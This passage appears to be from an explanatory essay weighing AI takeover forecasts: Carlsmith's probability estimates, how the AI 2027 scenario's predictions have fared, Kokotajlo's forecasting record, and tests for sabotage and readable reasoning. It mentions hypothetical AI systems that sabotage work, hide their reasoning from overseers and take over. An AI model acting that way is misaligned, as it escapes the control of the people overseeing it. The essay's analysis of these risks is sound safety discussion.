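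Carlsmith's numbers show the same thing. If people were certain to build very capable AI, the probabilities of his first two claims would rise to 100%, and the product of all his probabilities would rise from 5% to about 10%. Any further increase would require evidence about whether developers can give AI the right aims and whether people can stop it. If the AI arrived early, that might affect those probabilities too, since developers would have had less time to solve alignment.

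The *AI 2027* team has mostly graded its predictions about benchmarks, computing power, revenue and research speed. Its political predictions have done worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government pools the country's AI research in mid-2026, but by August the team thought this had probably not happened. This miss matters more to the takeover scenario than a low benchmark score would, because OpenBrain's leaders ignore their safety team due to the race with China.

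Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes partly from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021 that anticipated much of what happened. He has said that *AI 2027* feels more speculative to him than the earlier scenario, because it follows ordinary trends for about two years and then moves on to an intelligence explosion. His earlier success is a reason to take the first part of *AI 2027* seriously. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict an intelligence explosion, since nobody has yet had a chance to demonstrate that skill.

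Some predictions about control can be tested before any takeover. If models as capable as those in *AI 2027* arrive on schedule but still reason in readable English, and careful tests find no sabotage, the scenario will have predicted the speed of progress correctly but not the developments that lead to disaster.
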